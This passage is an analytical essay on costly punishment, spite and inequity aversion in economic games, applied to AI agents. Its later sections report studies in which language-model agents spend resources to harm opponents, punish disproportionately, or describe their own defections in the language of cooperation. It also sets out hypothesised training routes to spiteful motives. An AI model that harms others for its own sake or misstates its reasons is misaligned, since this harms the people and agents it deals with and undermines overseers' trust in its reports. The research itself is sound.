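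Players who had just been punished were more likely to punish contributors in the next round. This is consistent with revenge, although they had to guess who had punished them. Antisocial punishment was also harsher in countries where the rule of law is weaker and people are more tolerant of tax evasion and fare-dodging. A correlation across 16 groups of students can't show that weak institutions cause antisocial punishment, but the differences between groups do mean that punishment that helps in Boston or Zurich may not help elsewhere. An AI agent that learned to punish by imitating people in general would learn from places where antisocial punishment is harsh as well as from places like Boston and Zurich.

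Players can also punish contributors by mistake. Ambrus and Greiner (2011) ran long games in which players had either reliable or unreliable information about what others had contributed. When the information was reliable, harsher punishments raised both contributions and earnings. When it was unreliable, punishment of ordinary strength lowered earnings even in the long run. Very severe punishment produced about the same earnings as no punishment, because the gains from extra cooperation only just offset the losses from punishing.

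### Fourteen features at once

Most of these experiments changed only one or two features of a game, which makes it hard to tell which features matter most. In *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games*, Alsobay, Rand and colleagues (2025) varied 14 features at once. Groups had between 2 and 20 players, and games lasted between 1 and 30 rounds. The games also differed in the return on contributions, the cost of punishing and the size of the penalty, and in whether players could chat, reward one another or see one another's earnings. Each game that allowed punishment had a counterpart with the same settings that didn't. The 7,100 participants, recruited online, made 147,618 decisions under 360 conditions.

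The first wave of experiments covered 320 conditions, spread evenly across the range of possible games, and ran each one once to look for patterns. The second ran 40 new, randomly chosen conditions 8 to 12 times each to check whether the patterns held.

Games with different returns are hard to compare by earnings alone, so Alsobay and colleagues used a measure called normalised efficiency:

normalised efficiency = (group's earnings − earnings if nobody contributes) / (earnings if everybody contributes − earnings if nobody contributes).

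A score of 0 means the group did no better than a group of free-riders, and 1 means it did as well as a group of full contributors who never punish. In the running example, these groups earn 80 and 128 tokens. A group with one free-rider earns 116 and scores 36/48, or 0.75. If it then spends 4 tokens on punishing the free-rider, it earns 100 and scores 0.42 for that round. The score can fall below 0 if players punish without contributing, and exceed 1 if players reward each other.

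| Averages | Without punishment | With punishment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Contributions, first wave | 73% | 80% |
| Contributions, second wave | 74% | 82% |
| Normalised efficiency, first wave | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| Normalised efficiency, second wave | 0.72 | 0.68 |

Punishment raised contributions but, on average, left groups poorer. In the second wave, the loss was smaller and just short of statistical significance (p = 0.056). These players were also unusually cooperative. They contributed 73% without punishment, so they had less to gain from it than Engelmann and Nikiforakis's groups, which contributed about a quarter of their tokens without it.

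The effect of punishment varied widely between settings. In the first wave, it ranged from a 44% loss of efficiency (0.78 to 0.44) to a 43% gain (0.56 to 0.80). Each condition in that wave ran only once, so these figures are averages over clusters of similar games. In the second wave, which was more reliable, the effect ranged from a 44% loss to a 29% gain. Alsobay and colleagues estimate that only about a third of the variation between settings reflects real differences and the rest is noise, so the extremes are probably exaggerated. Still, statistical tests mostly indicated that the differences were more than chance.

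To find out which settings favour punishment, the researchers fitted a statistical model to the first wave and used it to predict the second. They then scrambled one feature at a time and measured how much the prediction error rose. Scrambling whether players could communicate raised it by 60%. The next most important features were whether tokens started in the players' own accounts or in the common fund (18%) and the number of rounds (11.5%). Communication consistently favoured punishment, whereas the effects of where tokens started and the number of rounds depended on the rest of the game.

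A chat window may matter so much because it helps punishers coordinate, a problem the simple arithmetic leaves out. If each of the three contributors separately spends 4 tokens on punishing the free-rider, the group loses 48 tokens instead of 16 and needs four rounds of compliance to recover them. If each waits for another to act, nobody punishes. Players who can talk can agree on who will punish and how much, and they can tell the free-rider what they expect before anyone spends anything. Alsobay and colleagues suggest similar explanations, but their experiment didn't test them. Groups that can talk also cooperate more without any punishment. The model adjusted for each setting's results without punishment, but in the first wave those results came from only one noisy game, so some of communication's apparent importance may come from this general benefit.

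Gächter, Renner and Sefton's fifty-round experiment showed that a long future can be enough for punishment to leave a group better off in one particular game, but it doesn't seem to be enough in general. In Alsobay and colleagues' data, longer games made punishment more effective only when players could communicate, and less so when they could see one another's earnings and punishments.

The ratio of punishment's effect to its cost, which researchers have often studied, barely improved the predictions. This is not very surprising, because the group needs two rounds of compliance to recover its losses whether each token spent on punishment removes 1 token, 4 tokens or anything in between. Cancelling the free-rider's gain destroys 24 tokens if each punishment token removes 1, and 15 if it removes 4. The free-rider's loss accounts for 12 of those tokens in both cases.

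Intuition was a poor guide to when punishment helps. Alsobay and colleagues asked 53 academics and 500 members of the public to predict how groups would fare once punishment was available. The average forecasts of the academics and of the public were both hardly better than guessing the same figure for every game, and none of the 553 people beat the statistical model. The test covered only 20 settings, but it is a reason not to give agents the ability to punish just because it seems bound to help.

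### Cheaper ways to deal with a free-rider

Premise 3 requires that no cheaper alternative would work. People have at least three substitutes for punishing one another: rewarding contributors, excluding free-riders, and leaving sanctions to a central authority. The table compares their cost for one round of the running example, assuming that rewards pass between players without loss and that exclusion doesn't change what the common project pays the remaining players.

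| Response to one free-rider | Three contributors | Free-rider | Tokens destroyed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Punish with 4 tokens | Lose 4 | Loses 12 | 16 |
| Pay 12 tokens for contributing | Pay 12 | Receives 12 | 0 |
| Exclude for a round | No change | Loses 24 | 24 |
| Central fine of 12, shared among the others | Gain 12 | Loses 12 | 0, apart from running costs |

A reward of 12 tokens makes contributing as profitable as free-riding, and the other three players can pay it out of the 24 they gain when the fourth contributes. But they have to pay it every round, while a threat of punishment that works costs them nothing. The steady contributors may also learn to hold out for payment. Groups can use both rewards and punishment, and Alsobay and colleagues found that punishment consistently did better in games that also allowed rewards.

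Exclusion reduces the group's total earnings more than punishment does in the round when it happens, and like punishment, it leaves the group better off only after two rounds of later compliance. But contributors lose nothing by excluding someone, so none of them has a reason to leave it to others. Fehr and Gächter describe a model by Hirshleifer and Rasmusen in which the power to ostracise lets entirely selfish players cooperate in every round but the last. However, exclusion works only where the group can keep someone out. A team can remove an agent from a shared code repository much more easily than a fishing firm can keep a rival off the open sea.

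A central authority can collect a fine instead of destroying the money, and it can punish an offence once when three angry players might each punish it. The offender also has no fellow player to take revenge on. Engelmann and Nikiforakis suggest that the risk of feuds may be why groups give the power to punish to a few people, such as the police or a head of department. Herrmann and colleagues see antisocial punishment as a reason modern societies leave punishment to the state. Neither experiment included such an authority, so this evidence is indirect. Herrmann and colleagues also argue that formal and informal sanctions work better together, since people punish contributors less where the law is strong. A central authority that makes mistakes or serves one faction would lose much of its advantage.

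### Punishment in groups of AI agents

The players in all these experiments were people, so we can only infer how the results apply to AI agents. How AI agents punish is a separate empirical question. But agents would typically communicate easily, have their actions logged and exist in many identical copies, and these three conditions should affect whether punishment leaves a group better off.

Agents can easily exchange messages, and communication was the best predictor of whether punishment helps. This suggests punishment would work better among agents than among the strangers in most laboratory games, who can't communicate. But messaging would also let agents agree in advance on shares, deadlines and fines, which would reduce the need for punishment. And communication between people may work through shame or a sense of obligation that agents' messages would not produce.

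Logging agents' actions should reduce the mistakes that made punishment so costly in Ambrus and Greiner's games, though even a good log may show only that an agent did its share of the work, not whether it did the work well. A log can also make things worse if it records who punished whom, because agents can use that information to retaliate and carry on a feud. A designer could show every agent what the others contributed but hide the punisher's name, as Engelmann and Nikiforakis did in their anonymous version. But a good log helps a central authority at least as much as it helps the players. Premise 3 looks weak where someone can read the log and impose a fine that everyone has agreed to. It is stronger where the agents' principals live under different laws or do not trust any common referee.

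The human experiments had no equivalent of a group of identical copies. Copies that work for different principals have a reason to free-ride, and they would all respond to a free-rider in the same way. In a human group some people punish and others hold back, which roughly limits the total punishment. Three copies with the same rule would all spend their 4 tokens or all spend nothing, unless the rule also assigned turns. Retaliation could be worse. Two of Engelmann and Nikiforakis's ten groups feuded, and the other eight limited the effect on the average. If a developer released an agent that always retaliated, a single mistake could start a feud in any group of its copies, and no member would be disposed to end it.

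## Punishing to deter and punishing out of spite

Whether an agent would end a feud depends largely on why it punishes. An agent that punishes to deter gives up resources to harm a free-rider because it expects the free-rider, or somebody watching, to behave better afterwards. It has a reason to stop once a feud is only using up tokens. An agent that punishes out of spite wants the wrongdoer to suffer, and would give up resources for that even if nobody's behaviour changed. It has no reason to stop while the other side still seems to deserve more, and in a feud each side usually thinks the other does.

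Spite is wanting to harm someone for its own sake, even when doing so leaves one worse off. Vengefulness is spite towards those one sees as wrongdoers.

The two motives lead to different choices in the public goods game. Punishing the free-rider costs a contributor 4 tokens and, if it works, brings in 8 more in every later round. An agent that punishes only to deter, and counts only its own earnings, should pay if

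8 × *p* × *n* > 4,

where *p* is the chance that the punishment works and *n* is the number of rounds left. With ten rounds left, any chance above 5% is enough. After the last round, *n* is 0 and the agent should never pay. A vengeful agent instead puts a value *v*, in its own tokens, on each token the wrongdoer loses. Each token it spends removes 3, so it pays if

3 × *v* > 1,

and neither *p* nor *n* makes any difference.

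### Telling the motives apart

A single act of punishment rarely reveals the motive, but changing the situation can.

| Change | Agent that punishes to deter | Agent that punishes as an end |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Punishing costs more | Stops when the cost exceeds the expected improvement | Stops when the cost exceeds the value it puts on the harm |
| The target can never learn of it | Stops | Continues |
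| The game is over | Stops | Continues |
| Others notice only half of all free-riding | Doubles the penalty | Keeps matching the penalty to the offence |

Changing the cost of punishing is the weakest of these tests, because agents that punish to deter and agents that punish out of spite both respond to it. It mainly identifies agents that follow a fixed rule and ignore the cost.

The second and third tests have an exception. An agent may have announced that it will punish free-riding in every round, including the last, because the announcement itself deters people. If it then punishes after the last round, it is keeping its word. This explanation can be ruled out only if the target neither knows of the policy beforehand nor learns of the punishment afterwards.

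The amount an agent spends on punishment also gives evidence of its motive. A contributor with 24 tokens who wants to draw level with a free-rider on 44 must spend 10 tokens instead of 4, which leaves them both with 14. An agent that values every token the free-rider loses equally, with *v* above one third, has no reason to stop before one of them runs out. A developer who wanted a vengeful agent to punish in moderation would therefore also have to limit how much it spends.

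By these tests, people punish at least partly for the sake of punishing. *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* (2023), from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a group that tries to prevent AI from causing suffering on a vast scale, draws on a 2019 review of research on revenge by Joshua Conrad Jackson and two colleagues. When people decide how severe a punishment should be, they pay more attention to whether it matches the offence than to whether it will prevent another. They take revenge on partners they know they will not meet again. The review also presents evidence that when researchers ask people to justify revenge and they mention deterrence, they are adding this reason afterwards.

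*Punishment isn't about the common good* (Raihani, 2021) suggests that human punishment may have begun as spite. Harming a rival can bring a relative advantage even when the punisher also loses something. For example, a punisher who spends 1 token to remove 3 from a rival gains 2 relative to that rival. Bacteria that release toxins show a similar pattern. On this account, people later used an existing urge to harm rivals to enforce norms, good or bad, which would help explain why people also punish contributors. Punishment may still support cooperation now, but this account weakens the assumption that an agent with the human urge would direct it at free-riders.

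### Is a threat better with a motive behind it?

The best reason to give an agent a vengeful motive is that others will believe its threats. Suppose the contributors warn the fourth player that they will punish free-riding in the last round. The fourth player can work out that punishing will gain the contributors nothing once the round is over, so they won't do it if they care only about deterrence. But if the fourth player knows that one of them would enjoy punishing, contributing may be the better choice, and then nobody has to punish. The motive is most useful in one-off dealings, where punishing can't bring any later benefit.

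Vengefulness deters others only if they can see it. The Center on Long-Term Risk cites models by Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya in which selection doesn't favour caring about other players' payoffs if nobody can observe such preferences. An agent that hides its vengefulness gives up some of its own payoff to punish but deters no one. And if a developer can prove to others that an agent is vengeful, it can probably also prove that the agent follows a rule, such as spending exactly 4 tokens to punish any last-round free-rider. Such a rule deters free-riding without giving the agent a desire for revenge. But someone has to write the rule in advance, whereas a vengeful agent would also react to kinds of cheating that nobody foresaw.

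An agent's motive also affects decisions that have nothing to do with deterrence. Suppose two firms' agents are negotiating fishing quotas, and a breakdown would cost each firm 10 tokens. One agent could push for 2 more tokens at the other firm's expense. If it cares only about its own firm, pushing is worthwhile if the risk of a breakdown is below about 17%. If it thinks the other firm has cheated and values each token that firm loses at half a token of its own, winning is worth 3 tokens and a breakdown costs only 5, so it will accept a risk of up to 37.5%. The Center on Long-Term Risk's main concern about spite is that it makes conflict seem less bad and victory more rewarding. The other side might give way more often, so spite doesn't necessarily increase the total losses from conflict, but two spiteful agents would be a bad combination.

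*In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) reviews an early simulation in which Horiguchi and colleagues prompted language-model agents to be both very bold and very vengeful. In two of ten runs, nearly all the agents cheated, and they punished those who had punished cheating. Their boldness may explain the cheating, but their vengefulness did not stop it.

### How training could produce spite

An AI agent could become spiteful without anyone intending it. The Center on Long-Term Risk counts an agent as spiteful if, under at least some conditions, it is "intrinsically motivated to frustrate other agents' preferences". This definition covers a general wish to harm, vengefulness, and spite towards a particular group. The Center's analysis describes four ways training could lead to such a motive.

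The first is as a **commitment device**. If an agent trains alongside others that can learn it is willing to bear losses in a conflict, they give way to it. The agent then scores better, and training reinforces the motive. Games like Chicken, in which the player more willing to crash wins, are especially likely to have this effect.

Training can also reward spite. If developers keep whichever agent finishes with the highest score, lowering the others' scores helps an agent as much as raising its own. In one game in *neuralFOMO* (2025), the language model Qwen-3-30B began by cooperating, but after its opponent made an aggressive move, it gave up four points to reduce the opponent's score. Competitive training would reward that trade, though we can't tell from a single transcript whether such training caused it.

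The third route is **imitation of people**, who often retaliate when it does them no good. The evidence on current assistants is fairly reassuring. In *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (2026), a model explained why an employee in a story had reported colleagues' wrongdoing or kept quiet about it. Overall, it attributed less malice to the characters than people did. It gave a competitive motive in at most 1% of its answers, but in 55% to 93% once the story mentioned a grudge. Explaining revenge is different from taking it, but the result fits Shapira and colleagues' finding that further training makes models worse at predicting people in repeated games. A developer who trains a model to simulate people faithfully would be trying to reverse that change, and could bring the vengefulness back.

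**Failed generalisation** is the least obvious route to spiteful punishment. Agents might cooperate in training because each would respond to a single defection by never cooperating again. Nobody defects, so no agent carries out the threat, and training cannot correct its harshness. The first defection after release, which may be an accident, would then trigger an untested punishment. A model may also learn a simple desire to harm defectors more easily than a calculation of when punishment works.

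These are hypotheses about mechanisms, and the analysis reports no experiments on them. In its later *Model Persona Research Agenda*, the Center on Long-Term Risk turned to studying how traits such as spitefulness, sadism and punitiveness emerge in language models. The agenda treats these traits as parts of a persona, a bundle of traits that tend to occur together in the text a model learns from. If that is right, training an agent to be vengeful towards cheats might also give it other traits that vengeful characters tend to have.

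### Less spite, and the risk of exploitation

To make spite less likely, developers can select agents by their absolute scores instead of their rank, give some reward for benefiting others, and replace zero-sum games with tasks that teach the same skills. They can also instruct the people who provide demonstrations not to model pointless retaliation, and filter any such retaliation out of the data. For the fourth route, they can search for situations that provoke conflict, so that excessive punishment comes up in training, and penalise spiteful behaviour there.

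Agents sometimes should punish, so penalising every punishment would remove deterrence along with spite. The Center on Long-Term Risk says good tests for telling the two apart don't yet exist. It is also unsure whether the remedies would work in the case that concerns it most, where an AI system has acquired goals its developers did not intend. It hopes a reduction in spite would last even then, because agents tend to preserve their own preferences. But developers would have to predict which motives training produces early on and which of those survive.

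Less spiteful agents might also get worse deals. A seller who knows that a buyer's agent will never take revenge may risk cheating it. The Center on Long-Term Risk accepts this but expects the effect to be small, because other agents may not know enough about how a developer trained its agent to notice the change, and some will have committed themselves to a hard line whatever the agent is like. It adds that its remedies would matter most for systems with unintended goals, and that worse deals for those systems are less of a concern. It judges reducing spite "moderately more likely to be net-positive than net-negative".

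The last argument does not help a firm whose agent works as intended. The first is stronger, but it also counts against building in spite, because spite gains nothing in bargaining if others can't detect it. Spite has an advantage over a published rule only where others can recognise the motive but would not believe the rule. That may be true of people who know each other well, but it is hard to think of a case involving software.

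### How AI agents punish

*Outraged AI* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2025) is the largest comparison of agents with people, and tested 4,068 agents and 1,159 adults. The agents were 1,017 copies of each of four models, each with a persona based on one of the human participants. In each of 60 rounds, one player divided 30 points with another, either equally or in their own favour, with 20–10 the most unequal split. The agent or person watching had 10 points and could give up a randomly set number of them, from 0 to 9, to reduce the divider's earnings to zero. Every round had new, unrelated players, so a punisher had no future dealings with them to protect.

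People punished more as the division became more unequal and less as the price rose. The agents punished more often than people, and their response to inequality was almost all-or-nothing, with the punishment rate jumping between a 15–15 split and a 16–14 split and then staying high. Price affected the agents less than it affected people, and GPT-3.5 even punished more when punishing was more expensive. The two models that reason before answering, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, responded more to price than the other two.

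The punishment is clearly disproportionate. A player who takes 16 of the 30 points has 1 more than an equal share and loses all 16, while a player who takes 20 has 5 more and loses 20. The penalty is therefore most disproportionate for the smallest offence, yet the agents hardly distinguished between the two offences. They seem to follow a rule to punish any unequal split, rather than to be deterring unfairness or taking revenge in proportion to the wrong, and Liu and colleagues suggest something similar.

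Liu and colleagues also found that agents punished more if they first reported how they felt, and that this effect was larger in three of the four models than in people. They take this as evidence that emotion-like states guide the agents' decisions. A simpler explanation is that a question about feelings makes a model more likely to write an account of outrage, in which punishment is the natural next step. Liu and colleagues ran an extra experiment in which people answered a maths question instead of the one about feelings, but they did not run a matching experiment with the agents.

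Other studies also find that models adjust their enforcement of norms less finely than people do. In *Beyond Right and Wrong* (2026), several models became almost certain to act against a norm violator at moderate levels of emotion, while people's reactions rose more gradually. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026), people decided how much money to give someone they might disapprove of and used the full range of 0 to 30 cents, while Claude and GPT-4o gave either nothing or 15 cents.

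Agents looked much less punitive when they could also reward one another. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had seven copies of a model play a public goods game for 15 rounds. In each round, agents chose whether to join a group that allowed rewards and punishments. Members of that group could spend a token to give another agent 1 token or to remove 3 from it. The table compares some of the models with people in an earlier experiment by Gürerk and colleagues.

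| | Mean contribution (of 20) | Punishments per reward | Mean earnings per round |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 18.3 | 1.66 | – |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 0.06 | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0.00 | 48.1 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 0.60 | 39.8 |
| o3-mini, high reasoning effort | 12.6 | 0.88 | 37.0 |

Every model preferred rewards, which is some evidence against a general appetite for harm. But each punishment destroys 4 tokens and a reward destroys none, so even a minority of punishments can be expensive. Without any sanctions, agents would earn 40 tokens if nobody contributed and 52 if everybody contributed in full. At o3-mini's level of contributions they would have earned about 47.5. They earned 37.0, so punishment must have destroyed about 10.5 tokens per agent per round, more than cooperation had added. (That figure comes from a single run.)

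*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) tested six sizes of the Qwen 2.5 model in the same game Herrmann and colleagues used. Punishment raises people's final-round contributions by about 12 tokens, but the agents' contributions were 0.25 to 2.3 tokens lower with punishment than without it. In three of the six sizes, agents that contributed more received more punishment, but the largest model punished low contributors.

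People who punish contributors are often taking revenge, but Teo found almost no correlation between the punishment an agent received in one round and the punishment it gave in the next. This is weaker evidence against revenge than it seems, because the example prompt for the punishment decision lists only what everyone contributed that round. An agent reading it would not know that anyone had punished it. Teo also warns that the targeting of high contributors varied with model size and wording, and that the software recorded unreadable answers as zero punishment.

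The poor results for small models aren't limited to one model family. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, ran a very similar game with small open-weight models from several developers. The option to punish lowered final contributions in four of the nine models where he could make the comparison. Contributions fell most in the models that spent the most on punishment and did not change in the two that never punished. The spending could be a response to falling contributions as well as a cause.

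Punishment can work among agents. *Bias Cascade* (2026) describes a case in which agents punished at the start, and contributions then rose and stayed high without further punishment, which is what a deterrent should achieve. In another experiment, covered in *In Search of Machine Normativity*, Claude agents punished sparingly and scored somewhat higher with the option to punish than without it, while Gemini agents punished too much and lost resources.

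### Why the results differ

Much of the contrast between the first two studies must come from the situation rather than the choice of models. DeepSeek-V3 punished nearly every unequal split in Liu and colleagues' game but gave about twenty rewards for each punishment in Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' game. Versions of o3-mini also took part in both studies.

Whether an agent punishes probably depends partly on whether it is a bystander or a victim. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) gave models a single decision about whether to punish, repeated 100 times in each role. GPT-4o punished 98 times as a third party but only 13 times when the other player had wronged it, and o1 punished 59 times as a third party and 4 times as the victim. A vengeful agent would punish more often as the victim. The difference might reflect training to stand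 up for others but not take offence oneself. But Gemini 2.0 Flash punished every time in both roles, so the pattern isn't general.

The available options matter too. Liu and colleagues' agents could only wipe out the divider's earnings or do nothing, so they could not express mild disapproval. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' agents could choose how much to punish, and could encourage contributors instead of harming free-riders. Teo's agents could choose how much to punish but could not give rewards.

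The effects of wording seem less predictable. Teo called the same penalty a punishment, a deduction, a fee or points, and found no consistent effect on contributions. But asking a question about feelings changed how often Liu and colleagues' agents punished. Even trivial changes can have large effects in small models. When Bin Tareaf swapped the order of the two options in a prisoner's dilemma, one model's cooperation fell by 58 percentage points.

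### Newer models

The three main studies all used small or superseded models, and no published experiment seems to have given the strongest models of late 2026 the option of costly punishment. Somewhat newer models have been tested on related questions.

The threat of punishment probably works on some AI agents, and others don't need it. In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker*, Seyedin, Yun and colleagues (2026) added a manager to a public goods game who could reward and punish the other players. The share of rounds in which Grok 3 contributed anything rose from 16% to 100%. But only the groups with a manager could talk, and in a separate comparison talking alone raised Grok's figure from 4.5% to 95%, so the manager may have added very little. Groups of mixed models give a fairer test because they could talk with or without a manager. Removing the manager reduced cooperation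 by 9 to 19.5 percentage points in the mixed groups that included Qwen, the least cooperative model, and by only half a point in the one without it.

The same difference appears in the last round of a repeated game, when the other player can no longer respond to a defection. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) found that Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time up to the ninth of ten rounds and never in the tenth. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in the tenth. A believable threat of last-round punishment would be much more useful against Gemini than against Claude.

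*From Apology to Action* (2026) tested what some of the newest models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, do after another player exploits them. Mistral Large 3 defected in 59 of 60 trials, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 39, Claude in 28 and GPT-5.5 in 2. Defecting had the higher payoff in that round, so this isn't costly punishment, and it could be self-protection as easily as revenge. Some agents described their defection in the language of cooperation and restoring trust, which suggests that agents' own explanations of why they punish are unreliable.

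When agents write the rules themselves, they seem to avoid punishing one another. In *Internal vs. External* (2026), agents in 30 runs discussed what rules their group should have. They proposed many penalties, but always had an overseer or the system impose them. None of the groups proposed that members should give up resources of their own to punish each other, although an evolutionary search for rules did produce such a rule.

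Whether agents punish to deter or for its own sake is still largely untested. Teo varied whether agents knew when the game would end, but examined only the effect on contributions. A direct test would run two further versions of Liu and colleagues' game, one in which the agent will meet the same divider again and one in which the divider can never find out about the punishment. An agent that punished equally often in both would not be punishing to deter.

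## Inequity aversion and the rejection of unfair offers

Turning down a low offer is also a form of costly punishment. If the buyer's agent turns down the $68 bicycle, its principal loses $2 and the seller loses $38. Economists often explain such refusals by inequity aversion, which has two forms. An AI agent could have either form without the other. Disadvantageous inequity aversion, roughly envy, leads people to refuse low offers and sometimes to punish. Advantageous inequity aversion, roughly guilt, keeps them from taking more than others get.

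### The Fehr-Schmidt model

Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, put both halves into one formula. If a player receives *x* and the other player receives *y*, the first player's utility is

*U* = *x* − α × max(*y* − *x*, 0) − β × max(*x* − *y*, 0).

In Fehr and Schmidt's model, a player's utility is their own money, minus α for every dollar they are behind and minus β for every dollar they are ahead. They assume that α is at least as large as β, so being behind hurts at least as much as being ahead. They also assume that β is below 1, because a player with a β of 1 would be willing to throw away a dollar to be a dollar less far ahead. They put no upper limit on α.

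In the ultimatum game, a responder who accepts a share *s* below one half ends up 1 − 2*s* behind the proposer. Rejecting leaves both with nothing, which has a utility of 0. The responder therefore accepts if

*s* − α(1 − 2*s*) ≥ 0, or equivalently *s* ≥ α/(1 + 2α).

A responder with an α of 0.5 rejects any offer below one quarter of the gain, and one with an α of 1 rejects any offer below one third. However large α is, the threshold stays below one half. The seller who names $68 offers the buyer 5% of the gain, which a buyer with an α of only about 0.06 would refuse.

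Guilt never causes a refusal in this model. A responder who gets more than half could make the outcome equal only by destroying the whole sum, which costs too much at any β below 1. Guilt matters when a player decides how much to take. A dictator who gives away a share *s* keeps 1 − *s* and is 1 − 2*s* ahead, so

*U* = (1 − *s*) − β(1 − 2*s*) = 1 − β + (2β − 1)*s*.

Each dollar given away costs the dictator a dollar but narrows the gap by two. The dictator therefore splits the money equally if β is above 0.5 and gives nothing if β is below 0.5. In one experiment that Fehr and Schmidt cite, however, about 20% of dictators gave nothing, 20% gave half and 60% gave something in between. The model can account for this if guilt per dollar is stronger when the gap is wide.

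For larger groups, the formula averages envy and guilt over all the other players. In the running example, three contributors have 24 tokens each and the free-rider has 44. If one contributor spends a token to remove 3 from the free-rider, the gap between them shrinks by 2, but the punisher also falls 1 behind each of the other two contributors. These changes cancel out, leaving the punisher a token poorer and just as envious as before. An agent built on this formula would therefore never punish alone in that game, whatever its α. With only two players, an α above 0.5 would be enough to make it punish. In the four-player game, the three contributors can keep up punishment together if α + β is above 1.5 for each of them, because anyone who holds back then feels guilty towards the other two as well as more envious of the free-rider.

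### What people refuse

In the ultimatum experiments that Fehr and Schmidt collected, 71% of offers gave the responder between 40% and 50% of the sum, and fewer than 4% gave less than 20%. Offers were similar when Indonesian players divided a sum worth three months of their income. Responders typically reject offers below 20%, according to *Know your neighbor*, a study of social context and fairness. Rejection rates differ between Americans and Fijian villagers, and they were also significantly higher in the United States and Slovenia than in Japan and Israel.

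Selfish proposers can also make generous offers. The table below shows the mix of responders that Fehr and Schmidt assumed, which fits the ultimatum results. For each type of responder, the last column gives the average share of the sum that a proposer keeps by offering the minimum that type will accept, counting refusals as zero.

| α | Assumed share of people | Lowest share accepted | Proposer keeps on average |
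| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 30% | Anything | 30% |
| 0.5 | 30% | 1/4 | 45% |
| 1 | 30% | 1/3 | 60% |
| 4 | 10% | 4/9 | 56% |

In Fehr and Schmidt's model of the ultimatum game, a completely selfish proposer does best by offering a third of the money. Fehr and Schmidt chose the model's parameters to match results from this game, so the fit there proves little, but they also tried the same parameters on other games. The parameters imply that 61% of random groups of four could sustain full cooperation in a public goods game with punishment. In experiments, about 80% of people cooperated fully.

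The power to refuse is worth much less when other responders can accept. In one experiment, a single proposer faced several responders, any of whom could accept the offer. By the fifth round, 71% of responders would accept an offer of zero, and no proposer offered as much as a quarter. The responders may still have cared about fairness, but a responder who expects somebody else to accept can't prevent the unequal outcome by refusing, and can only miss out on the money. The buyer's agent would be in the same position if other people wanted the bicycle at $68.

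### What a refusal expresses

Several motives could produce the choices the formula describes. One theory, strong reciprocity, holds that people reward kindness and punish unkindness even when doing so leaves them worse off overall, and that a single preference for fairness drives both. If so, people who reject unfair offers should also be unusually cooperative. Yamagishi and colleagues (2012), in *Rejection of unfair offers in the ultimatum game is no evidence of strong reciprocity*, tested this by having the same people play several games. They found no correlation between rejecting unfair offers and cooperating in the other games. They suggest that people reject such offers to avoid accepting an inferior status.

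Brethel-Haurwitz, Stoycos and colleagues (2016), in *Is costly punishment altruistic?*, found that adults with a record of extraordinary altruism rejected unfair offers no more often than other people did. People who described themselves as altruistic did reject more, but the extraordinary altruists didn't score higher on self-reported altruism than other people. Rejecting unfair offers seems to have little to do with helping people outside the game.

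The impunity game is a harder test for inequity aversion. A responder who refuses gets nothing, but the proposer keeps their own share, so refusing makes the outcome more unequal. A responder who follows the Fehr-Schmidt formula should always accept. In experiments, roughly 30% to 40% of people who received an unfair offer still refused it. Spite doesn't explain these refusals either, since the proposer loses nothing, but anger and a refusal to be treated as inferior both do.

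Researchers disagree about how much emotion drives the rejection of unfair offers. *Rejection of Unfair Offers Can Be Driven by Negative Emotions* reports evidence from anonymous ultimatum games, where a responder has no reputation to protect. *Social preferences trump emotions in human responses to unfair offers* concludes that preferences about outcomes outweigh anger when the two conflict. Spite probably also explains some rejections. *Short- and long-run goals in ultimatum bargaining* found that impatient people were more likely to play spitefully.

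These motives may all have lasted because people who refused unfair offers did better over a lifetime of dealing with others who remembered their refusals. In an evolutionary model by Nowak, Page and Sigmund, fair offers and refusals resembling those of real players appeared only when players could learn how their partners had behaved before. Models without reputation are less convincing. In *Evolution and the ultimatum game*, Akdeniz and van Veelen reviewed the main ones and found that two well-known results came mostly from a bias in how the models generated new strategies.

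The motive a designer chooses for an agent affects how it behaves in the impunity game. An agent built on the formula would take the free money, while one that closely imitated people would sometimes turn it down, losing its principal money without affecting anyone else.

### Envy and guilt in learning agents

Years before language models played these games, Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018) built envy and guilt separately into AI agents in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*. The agents learned by trial and error to increase a reward, and the researchers subtracted a penalty from it whenever an agent was behind the others (envy) or ahead of them (guilt). Because the agents earned rewards at different moments, the penalty depended on differences between their running totals, in which recent rewards counted for more.

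Groups of five agents played two video games about collecting apples. In Cleanup, apples grow only if some agents leave the field to clear waste from the water supply. In Harvest, apples grow back faster where more of them remain, and a patch that the agents strip bare never recovers. In both games, an agent could also give up 1 unit to fine another agent 50 units. Each apple was worth 1 unit.

| | Cleanup | Harvest |
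| --- | --- | --- |
| Agents with guilt | Much better than selfish agents | Slightly better |
| Agents with envy | No more cooperative | Much better, even with one envious agent in five |

Guilt worked in Cleanup because an agent that was ahead could get rid of the penalty most quickly by cleaning, which produced apples for the others. Two agents in each group did most of the cleaning. Envy led agents to fine one another, but that didn't make cleaning more attractive. In Harvest the agents had to learn to hold back, and an envious agent fined the heaviest collectors just as they were taking too much. Guilt worked poorly there because who was ahead depended on the changing arrangement of the apples.

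The penalties stopped helping when Hughes and colleagues delayed them. The agents had trouble connecting an apple taken now with a shortage much later, and an immediate penalty gave them an early signal. This part of the benefit may not carry over to current agents. A language model can read that a stripped patch won't recover and doesn't need to learn this through envy, although it may still have an incentive to take the last apples.

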